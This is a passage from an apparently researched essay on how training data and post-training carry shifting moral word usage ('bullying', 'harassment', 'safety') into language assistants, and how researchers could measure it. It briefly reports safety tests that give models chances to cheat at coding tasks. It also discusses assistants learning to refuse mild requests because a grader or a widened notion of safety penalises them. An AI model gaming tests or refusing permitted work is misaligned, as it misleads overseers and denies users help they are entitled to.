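Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both shifts were towards the most common stance in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

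Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, models trained on WildChat learned neutrality from GPT-3.5's ordinary answers, without anyone choosing it as a norm.

The researchers next applied preference optimisation, comparing three common methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer when they used UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

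| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which seems too strong. The rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the rise in support for immigration after training on Alpaca. Still, most of the changes are much smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat.

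Their explanation is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style, tone or length. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests, and then marked the supporting answers as better. With this data, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of what that method maximises:

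Average reward − β × distance from the fine-tuned model

The second term penalises the model for moving away from what it learned from the example answers. When the researchers made β smaller, PPO changed the stances more.

The same reasoning should apply to moral words, though nobody has tested it. If raters pick the clearer or more polite answer, and both answers use "bullying" in the same sense, their choices will do little to change how the assistant uses the word. Example answers that use "bullying" for milder cases should change its usage more.

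Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* offers similar evidence from much larger models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at a programming task, these models behaved much like the production versions, which had also gone through other training stages. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families. The result also reflects pre-training and fine-tuning together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

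Neither study tracked a difference between historical periods from a base model to the assistant trained from it. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left out pre-training. The closest evidence is still the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which some effects of stories about AI in the pre-training text persisted after the models received the same post-training.

Developers may also find it hard to remove a habit by deleting the examples that display it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers examined several traits, including confusion about the date. If moral usage behaves similarly, deleting example answers that call a minor setback a "trauma" might not stop an assistant from using the word that way.

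### Which period finished assistants fit best

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981, in rounds called waves. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, took 75 opinion questions that waves 5, 6 and 7 had in common. These waves ran from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The researchers had models give a percentage for each answer option and compared the results with the survey:

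Alignment = average over questions of (1 − WD ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of options. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other.

In an invented question with four options, people's answers divide 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, while the model's divide 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Turning one distribution into the other means moving answers by half a step on average, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83. Identical percentages would score 1.

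Both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 aligned best with wave 7, the latest wave, but this result covers only a few countries. Liu and colleagues kept countries whose alignment with the model was within 0.02 of their alignment with the average of human answers worldwide, a limit set so that at least five countries would remain. They seem to have chosen the countries by their wave 7 scores, which could itself favour that wave.

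Liu and colleagues suggest that the models fit recent opinion because most of the people who supplied feedback for fine-tuning did so in recent years. This is a conjecture, since they didn't vary the raters. They also suggest that mobile internet and social media have made recent data more accessible. That explanation would work through pre-training, and it fits the evidence that web corpora consist mostly of recent pages. All the models they tested were instruction-tuned, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

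Testing a base model alongside the assistant built from it would help. If the base model already fits wave 7 best, recent text is enough to explain the result. If the base model fits an earlier wave and the assistant fits wave 7, something in post-training must have caused the shift. Raters would be only one possible cause, because model-written examples and written principles are recent too.

### When opinion moves and predictions don't

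In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether models capture changes in a country's opinions. They built 10,360 pairs from two international surveys. Each pair contains the same question, asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year between 1985 and 2022. Six models predicted the full distribution of answers for both years. This tests a model's knowledge of what a population believes, whereas Liu and colleagues came closer to testing its default judgement, because their main prompts asked questions without assigning the model a nationality.

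The spread of answers matters because opinion can change while the most common answer stays the same. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

In Canada, attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, yet Llama 3.3 70B predicted similar answers for both years. This result was typical. For each model, Saha and colleagues excluded the quarter of question-and-country pairs it predicted worst, then examined the remaining pairs in which opinion had moved by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same kind of distance as Liu and colleagues. In 80% to 87% of these pairs, the predictions for both years were closest to the same year's survey. Each prediction was closest to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%.

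When opinion had changed a lot, the models more often got the direction right but captured a smaller share of the change. They did especially poorly on World Values Survey questions about democracy, where they predicted both years accurately in 71% of pairs with stable opinion and 17% of pairs with strong change.

Naming the year in the prompt improved 20% to 44% of predictions but made a similar share worse. On average, it helped all six models only when opinion had changed very strongly and the prompt named the older year. These results would fit the account of a base model as a mixture of periods if naming a year only slightly changes how much the model draws on text from that period. Later writing about a country's past may also make the periods harder to tell apart. Post-training could also contribute, and Saha and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't compare assistants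 with their base models.

A date can have a much stronger effect when it is associated with a famous event. In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 to name the most important problem facing Germany as particular survey respondents would. For spring 2020, 92.4% of its answers concerned health policy, because of COVID-19. Real respondents also turned to health policy, but their answers varied much more. A model can learn that a pandemic began in 2020 from many explicit reports, but few texts explicitly describe a gradual change in attitudes.

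When the prompt named a country but no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. This result and Liu and colleagues' can both be true, although they seem to conflict. By chance, the newest survey would be the closest match about a third of the time for a question with three surveys, and half the time for a question with two. Liu and colleagues also averaged over 75 questions in a few countries, and an average can be highest for the latest wave even if many single questions fit an earlier one.

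*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on ten measures from the World Values Survey in 40 countries. The models generally placed a country near its most recent surveyed position but tended to lag several years behind it. They also rarely reproduced reversals in the direction of a country's values.

Finished assistants therefore seem to reflect the fairly recent past rather than the present. The lag resembles the gap between stated and effective cutoffs, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. These surveys measure attitudes, not how broadly people apply words for harm, so an assistant could match Canadian opinion on abortion in 2022 and still use "bullying" as writers did in 2015.

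### How an undefined word lets older usage back in

Suppose a developer writes a rule in 2026 that forbids an assistant from helping anyone harass another person. One of Arlene's colleagues then asks it for ideas for another prank. The rule applies only if the prank counts as harassment, but its wording doesn't settle that. The assistant has to decide based on how it learned to use the word "harass", largely in pre-training.

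Suppose a developer trains an assistant not to help with harassment, and a user asks it for more jokes to tell about a coworker. The assistant would probably help if its training text mostly used "harassment" for threats and persistent pursuit, but would probably refuse if writers had extended the word to repeated jokes at work. Two developers could therefore adopt identical rules on the same day and get different behaviour, because their models learned from text with a different mix of periods.

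This is an inference from how the training works. A direct test would apply the same rule and post-training to base models that differ only in how their training text used the word. The closest evidence is Feng and colleagues' finding that models trained on different partisan text differed slightly in how accurately they identified hate speech, even after identical fine-tuning. The text in that experiment differed mainly in source and politics, not in period.

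Claude's constitution could let changes in moral vocabulary affect Claude's values. Askell and colleagues write that an ethical term they leave unspecified should generally "signify whatever it normally does when used in that context", but normal usage differs between groups and changes over time. For example, they list "physical, psychological, financial, societal, or other harms" among the costs Claude should weigh, without saying how mild a psychological effect can be and still count as harm. They also expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because so much of its training text comes from people.

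A developer almost has to rely on the model in this way. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) notes that traditional programming could hardly enforce a ban on harming people, because "harm" is so ill-defined. A language model can apply such a ban to new cases because it has learned how people use the word, but it also learns any recent broadening of the word's meaning.

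A model that grades training answers could also introduce older or broader usage. If the grader counts the prank as harassment, it will rate refusals higher, and the assistant may learn to refuse even if its own pre-training text used "harassment" narrowly. The date of the grader's training text would then matter more to the assistant's behavior than the date of the assistant's own.

Other parts of the constitution could weaken the effect. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the benefits of helping, and not to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. A model that counts a mild prank as harm might therefore give it little weight. Developers can also include worked examples that show where a word stops applying, which should settle at least similar cases.

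### How "safety" has widened

Developers also use moral words to decide what to train and test for, and one of the most important is "safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that this word has undergone concept creep too. Its baseline comes from safety science, the engineering discipline behind industrial safety standards, where safety is commonly defined as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

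Fearnley and Habli argue that people who work on AI have extended the word horizontally to systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software and the erosion of democracy, and to existential risks, including human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Vertical creep concerns health. The older definition covered injury and severe psychological damage, but some researchers now want safety tests of language models to cover emotional wellbeing, and others include offensive language.

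Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists of statements by governments, research institutes and individual researchers, not counts from a diachronic corpus. They compare a definition from one field with usage in another, so a difference between fields could look like a change over time, as it can in a corpus whose mix of genres changes. Engineers may still use "safety" as they always have, while AI researchers and officials use it more broadly. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their account covers this change of context as well as change over time. Comparing the harms that AI papers from different years mention alongside "safety" would test more directly whether the word's meaning has changed.

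They don't say whether the broader meaning is better overall. It may lead developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people and state which harms they mean. It may also make the word vague and let companies present general improvements in ability as progress on safety.

Others had already objected to this broad use of "safety". After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched the word to include "pretty much all values under the sun". In 2024, the journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers. Both agree with Fearnley and Habli that the word's meaning has widened.

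If developers begin to use the word "safety" more broadly, an assistant could change even with the same pre-training text and raters. For example, if a safety test begins to penalise remarks that might lower a user's mood, developers who train models to do well on it will probably produce more cautious assistants.

Developers can limit such effects by defining their terms. Askell and colleagues use "broadly safe" to mean not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, and they discuss most other harms under ethics. Claude therefore doesn't have to infer the term's meaning from general usage. The ordinary, wider sense of "safe" may still affect how Claude applies the definition.

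## How can inherited normative drift be detected?

Researchers already have most of the tools to look for inherited normative drift. They could choose words whose changes over time are documented, describe acts from mild to severe, and ask models from different periods, separately, whether the word applies to each act and how wrong the act is. If the models' answers differed, the researchers would check for faults in the test and then search the training text for the cause.

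### Choosing words and writing cases

Inherited drift can be detected only if the word's use changed in the kind of text the models were trained on. "Bullying" broadened in psychology abstracts but hardly at all in general American text, so two models trained mostly on newspapers and novels might apply it in the same way. Where the training text is open, researchers should measure how the word is used in both corpora and write down which way they expect the models' answers to move. They also need to test a comparison word whose use stayed stable, to rule out the possibility that a model has become readier to apply every word.

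The Harm Concept Breadth Scale offers a model for writing the cases. For each of four concepts, McGrath and Haslam reviewed the research literature, charted how the concept had widened horizontally and vertically, and wrote scenes of 30 to 50 words to cover that range. People rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe this is an example of bullying" from 1 to 6, and each person's breadth score is their average rating. The researchers used ratings from half of the 350 respondents to discard weak scenes and ratings from the other half to check the result. They kept 40 of the original 66 scenes, ten for each concept. In the second half of the sample, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely ratings of the different scenes correlate, was 0.90 out of 1.

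Someone could score high on harm breadth simply because they apply categories broadly in general. To check this, McGrath and Haslam asked 17 unrelated questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether yeast is an animal. The number of "yes" answers correlated only weakly with harm breadth, at 0.22 among American online workers and −0.12 among Australian students. The same questions would help show whether a later model has a broader concept of bullying or just answers "yes" more often.

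It is less clear how well such scales pick up differences between periods, even in people. If people keep the concepts they grew up with, older people should have narrower ones, but McGrath and Haslam found no significant link between age and concept breadth among the American workers. However, Tse and Haslam (2023) found broader concepts of mental disorder among younger people in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*.

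Tse and Haslam also measured vertical breadth more directly. They wrote five versions of a scene for each of ten disorders, changing only the intensity, duration, number or effects of the symptoms. In a pilot study, 201 people rated the versions, and the researchers adjusted the wording to make the steps between them more even. Later participants said which of the five people described in each set had a disorder, giving a score from 0 to 5. For a short form, the researchers kept the version of each scene that divided participants most evenly. Scores on the short form correlated at 0.87 with scores on the longer scale.

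Borderline cases are the most useful for detecting drift, because models from any period will probably agree about the extremes. Arlene's case could become a set like this:

| Level | Invented description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A colleague hides Arlene's stapler once and returns it when she asks. |
| 2 | Colleagues hide her things about once a month, as they do to one another. She is embarrassed but does not tell them. |
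| 3 | She has asked them to stop, but they still do it about once a month. |
| 4 | They do it every week, and only to her, although she has asked them to stop. |
| 5 | Her manager and colleagues do it every day to make her resign. |

The descriptions avoid the word "bullying", and also "prank" and "joke", which already suggest that the act is harmless. A separate set could test horizontal breadth by keeping the severity the same and moving the act to a school, a family or an online game.

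Researchers should write new scenes rather than reuse the published ones. The scale has been freely available since 2020, so a model with a later cutoff may have learned the scenes and the discussion of them, while a model with an earlier cutoff can't have. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that such exposure can lead a model to repeat memorised patterns. They also ask whether a construct means the same thing in a model as in a person. An alpha of 0.90 among people doesn't guarantee that models' answers to the items will correlate, so researchers would have to check this again.

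### Separating the label from the judgement

For each scene, the researcher asks the model whether it is an example of bullying. The researcher then starts a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and asks how wrong the colleagues' behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 7, without using the word "bullying". In a third conversation, the researcher could ask what the company should do, which comes closer to testing the model's conduct.

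A base model may not follow instructions to answer "yes" or "no" or to choose a number on a scale, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to each answer. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) used answer probabilities this way to give survey questions to a base model. The researchers put each answer option to the model separately so that their order could not matter.

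A test that only asks whether a word applies to a case can be hard to interpret. *On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 16 fairly small models and about 3,300 people, recruited through an Italian radio programme, on 22 borderline cases of "violence". People chose "violence" 72.3% of the time and the models 71.9%, but the two groups differed widely on some cases. About 91% of people counted insults in private messages as violence, compared with half of the models. When a television host interrupted a guest who was about to call for a group's physical elimination, 27% of people and 81% of the models chose "violence".

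At least two of the models answered "violence" for every sentence. They still matched the majority of people on 17 of the 22 sentences (77.3%), because most people had also chosen "violence" for those. If the sentences don't range in severity, a model that always gives the same answer can look like one with a broad concept of violence. Stellato and colleagues also used only one prompt and did not ask how wrong the acts were, so their results can't show whether the models and the people differed in moral judgement or only in how they used the word.

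### A worked example

Suppose researchers give 40 mild cases to an earlier and a later model. The earlier model labels 12 of them "bullying" and the later one labels 20, but their average wrongness ratings are 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. This suggests that the use of the word has broadened with little change in moral judgement.

The change in the label is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If the researchers treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, its standard error is:

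√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with no change. With 40 cases, this method would detect a true difference of 0.20 less than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 90 cases.

However, the samples aren't independent, because both models judged the same 40 cases. Some mild cases are closer to bullying than others, and both models are likely to apply the label to those. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking at the cases on which the models disagree. The standard error then becomes:

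√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here b is the number of cases that only the later model labels as bullying, c is the number that only the earlier model does, and n is the total. The table shows two ways the same totals of 12 and 20 could arise.

| Invented data | Strong overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "bullying" | 11 | 6 |
| Only the later model | 9 | 14 |
| Only the earlier model | 1 | 6 |
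| Neither | 19 | 14 |
| Standard error | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven | 2% | 12% |

The last row comes from McNemar's test. If neither model were more likely to use the word, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split of nine to one would then be surprising, but 14 to six would not. If the models' answers overlap strongly, the 40 cases are about as informative as 90 independent ones. Pairing has no advantage if the models agree no more often than chance.

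The ratings of wrongness need the same treatment. If the difference between the two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6 across the cases, the average difference of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.09 and a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.29. The interval includes zero, but that alone doesn't establish that the judgement stayed the same. The researchers have to decide beforehand how large a change would matter. If they had chosen half a point, they could say that any change was smaller than that.

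The 20-percentage-point change in the use of "bullying" and the 0.1-point change in the rating are also in different units, but both can be converted to severity levels. If moving up one level raises the use of "bullying" by 25 percentage points and the rating by 0.8 points, the label has shifted by four-fifths of a level and the judgement by one-eighth of a level.

Asking each model about the same 40 cases a thousand times would measure its answers more precisely but would not add any cases. The result would also apply only to these two models. To attribute it to the periods their training text came from, researchers would need repeated training runs and the other matched conditions of a clean test.

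### When the form of the question causes the difference

Researchers should ask each question in several equivalent ways and report how much the answers vary before they accept a difference. A difference that appears with "Is this bullying?" but disappears with "Would you describe this as bullying?" doesn't reflect a stable disposition.

Models can also favour one answer whatever the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that a "yes" may reflect the model's verdict, a preference for the word "yes", or a preference for the option printed first. Huang ran about 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with different reasoning settings. The models were asked whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. The word "yes" came first in some versions and "no" in others, and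 further versions replaced the two words with the letters A and B.

On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed a bias of −0.91. A tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a tendency to choose the last option accounted for the other 0.21. The model tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of something and when asked whether it opposed it, so asking only one of these questions would have been badly misleading.

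GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of only −0.08 in the same test, but in the version with letters it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. Huang calls this pull verdict attachment, and reversing a yes-or-no question doesn't expose it. The pull also depends on how the question is worded. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of just swapping "approve" and "oppose", the pull fell to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

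A bias of this kind could produce the entire change in the worked example. Suppose the researchers also ask whether each scene is something other than bullying, and average the two estimates:

Corrected share = (share of "yes" to "bullying" + share of "no" to "something other than bullying") ÷ 2

| Invented data | "Yes" to "bullying" | "No" to "something other than bullying" | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
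| Earlier model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Later model, broader concept | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Later model, attracted to "yes" | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The biases in Huang's study did not follow release date or model size, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to newer models. Results were more consistent when models gave ratings on several scales, some with the ends reversed, or stated their decisions in their own words for a second model to classify. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of these free-form answers, and the median correlation between the resulting stances and the ratings was 0.87. The dilemmas were about whether to approve of an action, so these biases may be larger or smaller when the question is whether a word applies.

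### When the model changes without notice

Researchers often reach a model through an API, a connection to a company's servers. The company may change how the model works without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further fine-tuning, compression and new hidden instructions among the possible changes. If researchers test an earlier model in March and a later one in September, such a change could look like drift between periods.

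*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare the averages from two points in time and check whether they differ by more than they would if the samples were regrouped at random. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

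Researchers used a test based on models' output probabilities to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. The test can't distinguish new training from new hardware or software, so it doesn't show that a model's values changed. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, provided the probabilities it needs. *You've Changed* (2025) describes an alternative that compares samples of generated text.

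The simplest protection is to use models whose weights researchers can download and keep. Otherwise, they can test both models on the same days and repeat some questions later. When Huang repeated identical prompts after days or weeks, two Claude models gave the same answer about 98% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 86% of the time. Much of Luna's variation was probably random, since it also often gave different answers to the same prompt within one round of testing.

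### When the test set ages

A fixed test used to compare models from different years can become outdated because language keeps changing. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in hate speech, using 20 language models. One of its examples is "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. A model that relies on the older sense will miss the insult, and a test written before the change won't reveal the mistake.

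In their first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, written between 2017 and 2022. For each year, they calculated the F1 score for hateful posts, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct. The score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most models became worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying non-hateful ones. The researchers suggest that the models relied on older associations between words.

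Much of this decline may simply reflect a drop in the share of hateful posts in the samples, because the F1 score for hateful posts tends to fall when there are fewer of them, even if the model's skill stays the same. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it called every post harmless. If so, its scores on harmless posts imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to 29% in 2022. With that change, the F1 score of a classifier that always caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would fall from 0.76 to 0.63, enough to account for most of GPT-4o's decline.

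The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing pairs of sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs in which a new word from 2020 to 2023 replaced an older one without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models labeled one sentence hateful and the other not hateful in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. A drift test needs the same check because a newer word in the description of a scene might change a model's answer even when the act stays the same.

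The researchers also ranked the models on four established, undated hate speech benchmarks. These rankings had correlations of −0.28 to −0.15 with those from the first experiment and −0.31 to 0.19 with those from the second. Every confidence interval included zero. The results show that a high score on a fixed benchmark is poor evidence that a model copes well with change, though they don't show that high-scoring models cope worse.

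The answer key can also make drift harder to detect. Suppose annotators in 2018 marked a mild remark as harmless, and people in 2026 would call it hateful. A model that has adopted the newer usage will appear to have become less accurate when scored against the 2018 labels. A researcher who sees only the falling score can't tell whether the model has lost an ability or absorbed a change in society.

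A drift test doesn't need a fixed answer key because it compares two models, but both must be tested on the same scenes. Researchers could keep a core set of scenes described in plain language, add new ones in each round, and ask people to rate all of them again. The core scenes would make the rounds comparable, and the new ratings would show whether human usage had also changed.

### Tracing a difference to documents

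If a difference remains after these checks, researchers can look for its source in the training text. This requires an open corpus, such as those used to train the OLMo models.

An n-gram search counts every occurrence of an exact sequence of words. The search engine infini-gram does this quickly by alphabetically sorting the text from every starting position, so it can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. A researcher could count "workplace bullying" in both models' corpora, read a sample of the passages and estimate when people wrote them. A higher count in one corpus would show that its model had more opportunity to learn the phrase, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

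OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest passages of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The index includes post-training data, so OLMoTrace can use it to show whether a phrase about bullying also appears in the example answers. If it does, the difference may not come from pre-training.

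A bare "yes" would match many documents, so researchers would have to ask the model to explain its answer. Even then, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues stress. The model might have written the same sentence without that document. It might also have learned the idea from text that expresses it in other words, which matching would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in code, where renaming the variables broke up the matches and OLMoTrace often no longer ranked the true source first.

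The dates of the matching documents can also mislead, because most web text is recent and most matches will therefore be recent whatever the question. Researchers should compare these dates with those of the matches for answers about a word whose usage has not changed.

Influence estimates address causes more directly. Ideally, researchers would remove a document, train the model again and see whether its answers changed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually too expensive, so researchers estimate what would happen if a document counted slightly more in training. The standard formula for the influence of a document z is:

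Influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) measures how the loss on the document changes with the model's parameters, and ∇φ measures how the behaviour φ changes with them. H is the curvature of the overall training loss, which determines how far the parameters would shift if the document were given more weight. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows φ to be any behaviour that changes smoothly with the parameters. In the worked example, φ could be the average of log P("yes") − log P("no") over the 40 cases. A positive influence would then mean that giving the document more weight makes the model more inclined to say "bullying".

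Liu and colleagues consider this method unworkable for trillions of tokens. The way people use a moral word is also hard to trace to particular documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested such methods on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents the model had learned them from. The methods did worse when the corpus contained redundant or distracting documents. Thousands of writers helped to broaden "bullying", and removing any one of their texts would probably change nothing. Estimating the influence of whole groups of texts, such as all advice columns from the 2010s, would make more sense.

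| Method | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | How often an exact phrase occurs in the corpus | Whether the phrase affected the model |
| OLMoTrace | That part of an answer occurs word for word in training data | Whether the model learned it there |
| Influence estimate | Which documents probably push an answer up or down | Whether the approximation is right |
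| Retraining without a group of documents | Whether the group changes the answers of the retrained model | Whether a much larger model would respond in the same way |

The methods that need less compute are therefore most useful for choosing which documents to remove in a retraining experiment. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation.

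### When the training data are secret

Most widely used assistants have secret training data. Researchers can still run the label and wrongness tests on them, but a difference between two such assistants could come from pre-training, post-training or hidden instructions. Without more evidence, researchers should report the difference without calling it inherited normative drift.

Researchers can test whether text from different periods can produce a similar difference in an open model, using a method from Ahnert and colleagues. They collected 13.6 million tweets from 21,576 British users between November 2019 and June 2020 and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each week's tweets. Each time, they left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. They then asked each version questions from British opinion polls. For several emotions, the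 answers rose and fell with those of the people polled.

A researcher could train one adapter on forum posts from 2005 and another on posts from 2015, then give both versions the scenes about Arlene. If the two versions differed in the same way as the two secret models, training text would be a more plausible cause of the secret models' shift, but the test wouldn't show what those models had learned from. The 2005 version would not fully recover the usage of that time, a limitation it shares with other models fine-tuned on old text. The breadth of a moral word may also change too slowly for this method to detect, unlike the emotions in the British study, which changed sharply at the start of the pandemic.

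Developers could provide stronger evidence without publishing their data. Liu and colleagues note that a company can use OLMoTrace on any model if it has access to the full training data. The company could let outside researchers submit phrases and give them only counts by year and source type. It could also run the label and wrongness tests on its own base models, which would show whether a difference existed before post-training.

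## Should a model's norms stay fixed, follow society or be corrected?

A developer who finds inherited normative drift in a model has to decide whether to do anything about it. The answer depends partly on whether wider concepts of harm benefit people, and partly on how a society changes when one assistant answers millions of its members. Experiments and surveys give some evidence on the first question, but researchers study the second mostly through mathematical models and simulations.

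### Benefits and costs of wider concepts

Calling severe neglect of a child "abuse", or compulsive gambling an "addiction", gives people a reason to step in. Haslam and colleagues count this as a benefit of concept creep. They also list possible drawbacks: people may become over-sensitive to minor harms, take severe ones less seriously, feel less free to speak, and see a world of victims and villains. They call the results "mixed blessings" and say it would be naive to assume the benefits and drawbacks are equal.

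Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) predicted that people who learned about a kind of harm through marginal examples would regard it as less serious. Across five studies, 1,819 Americans learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through marginal examples, severe and typical ones, or a mixture. The paper's title, *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, states the predicted outcome. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a manager who has heard "bullying" used for hiding a colleague's stapler may react more calmly when an employee reports that colleagues are trying to drive her out.

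Haslam and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and McNally, who led some people to adopt a broader concept of trauma and then showed them a disturbing video. Those people were more likely to have lasting psychological effects from it.

The evidence for benefits is weaker. Tse and Haslam (2021), in *Inclusiveness of the Concept of Mental Disorder and Differences in Help-Seeking*, asked 102 Asian Americans and 110 White Americans whether the people in ten ambiguous descriptions had a mental disorder. Participants with broader concepts had more positive attitudes to professional help, but the correlation was only 0.21. Those who wanted more distance from people with mental disorders had more negative attitudes to help, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.39. White Americans had slightly broader concepts on average, which accounted for part of the difference in attitudes between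 the groups.

A correlation can't show that the broader concept came first, since people who already favour treatment may come to see more problems as disorders. The study also measured attitudes to getting help for oneself, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a broad concept of bullying would help Arlene get her colleagues to stop. Haslam and colleagues point out that even a real increase in help-seeking could mean either that people are overcoming barriers to care or that doctors are treating people who don't need it.

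So a developer has no general reason to remove recent usage or to welcome it. An assistant could say how serious a case is whenever it applies a broad label, which might keep some of the benefits of recent usage and avoid some of the drawbacks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Norms frozen at a cutoff date

A model's usage stays the same until its developer retrains it, while people's usage keeps changing. "Queer" was mainly a slur for a long time, but many of the people it targeted now use it for themselves. English writers used to call any unnamed doctor "he" and now often write "they". A model trained before these changes might flag "queer" as abuse and still call every doctor "he".

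A model with fixed norms would fall out of date as usage changed, and it might also slow the change. If people read and copy millions of replies in the old usage, anyone who wants to change a norm has to overcome the influence of those replies as well as ordinary habit. Minority usage is displaced most when software always returns the most probable wording.

Lock-in can preserve a broad concept as easily as a narrow one. But developers replace their models often, so a norm stays locked in only if each new model learns it again. This could happen if the old model influenced the text and ratings used to train the new one.

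### The feedback loop between people and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. Their mathematical model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make noisy measurements and consult the AI, which combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, the group locks in when:

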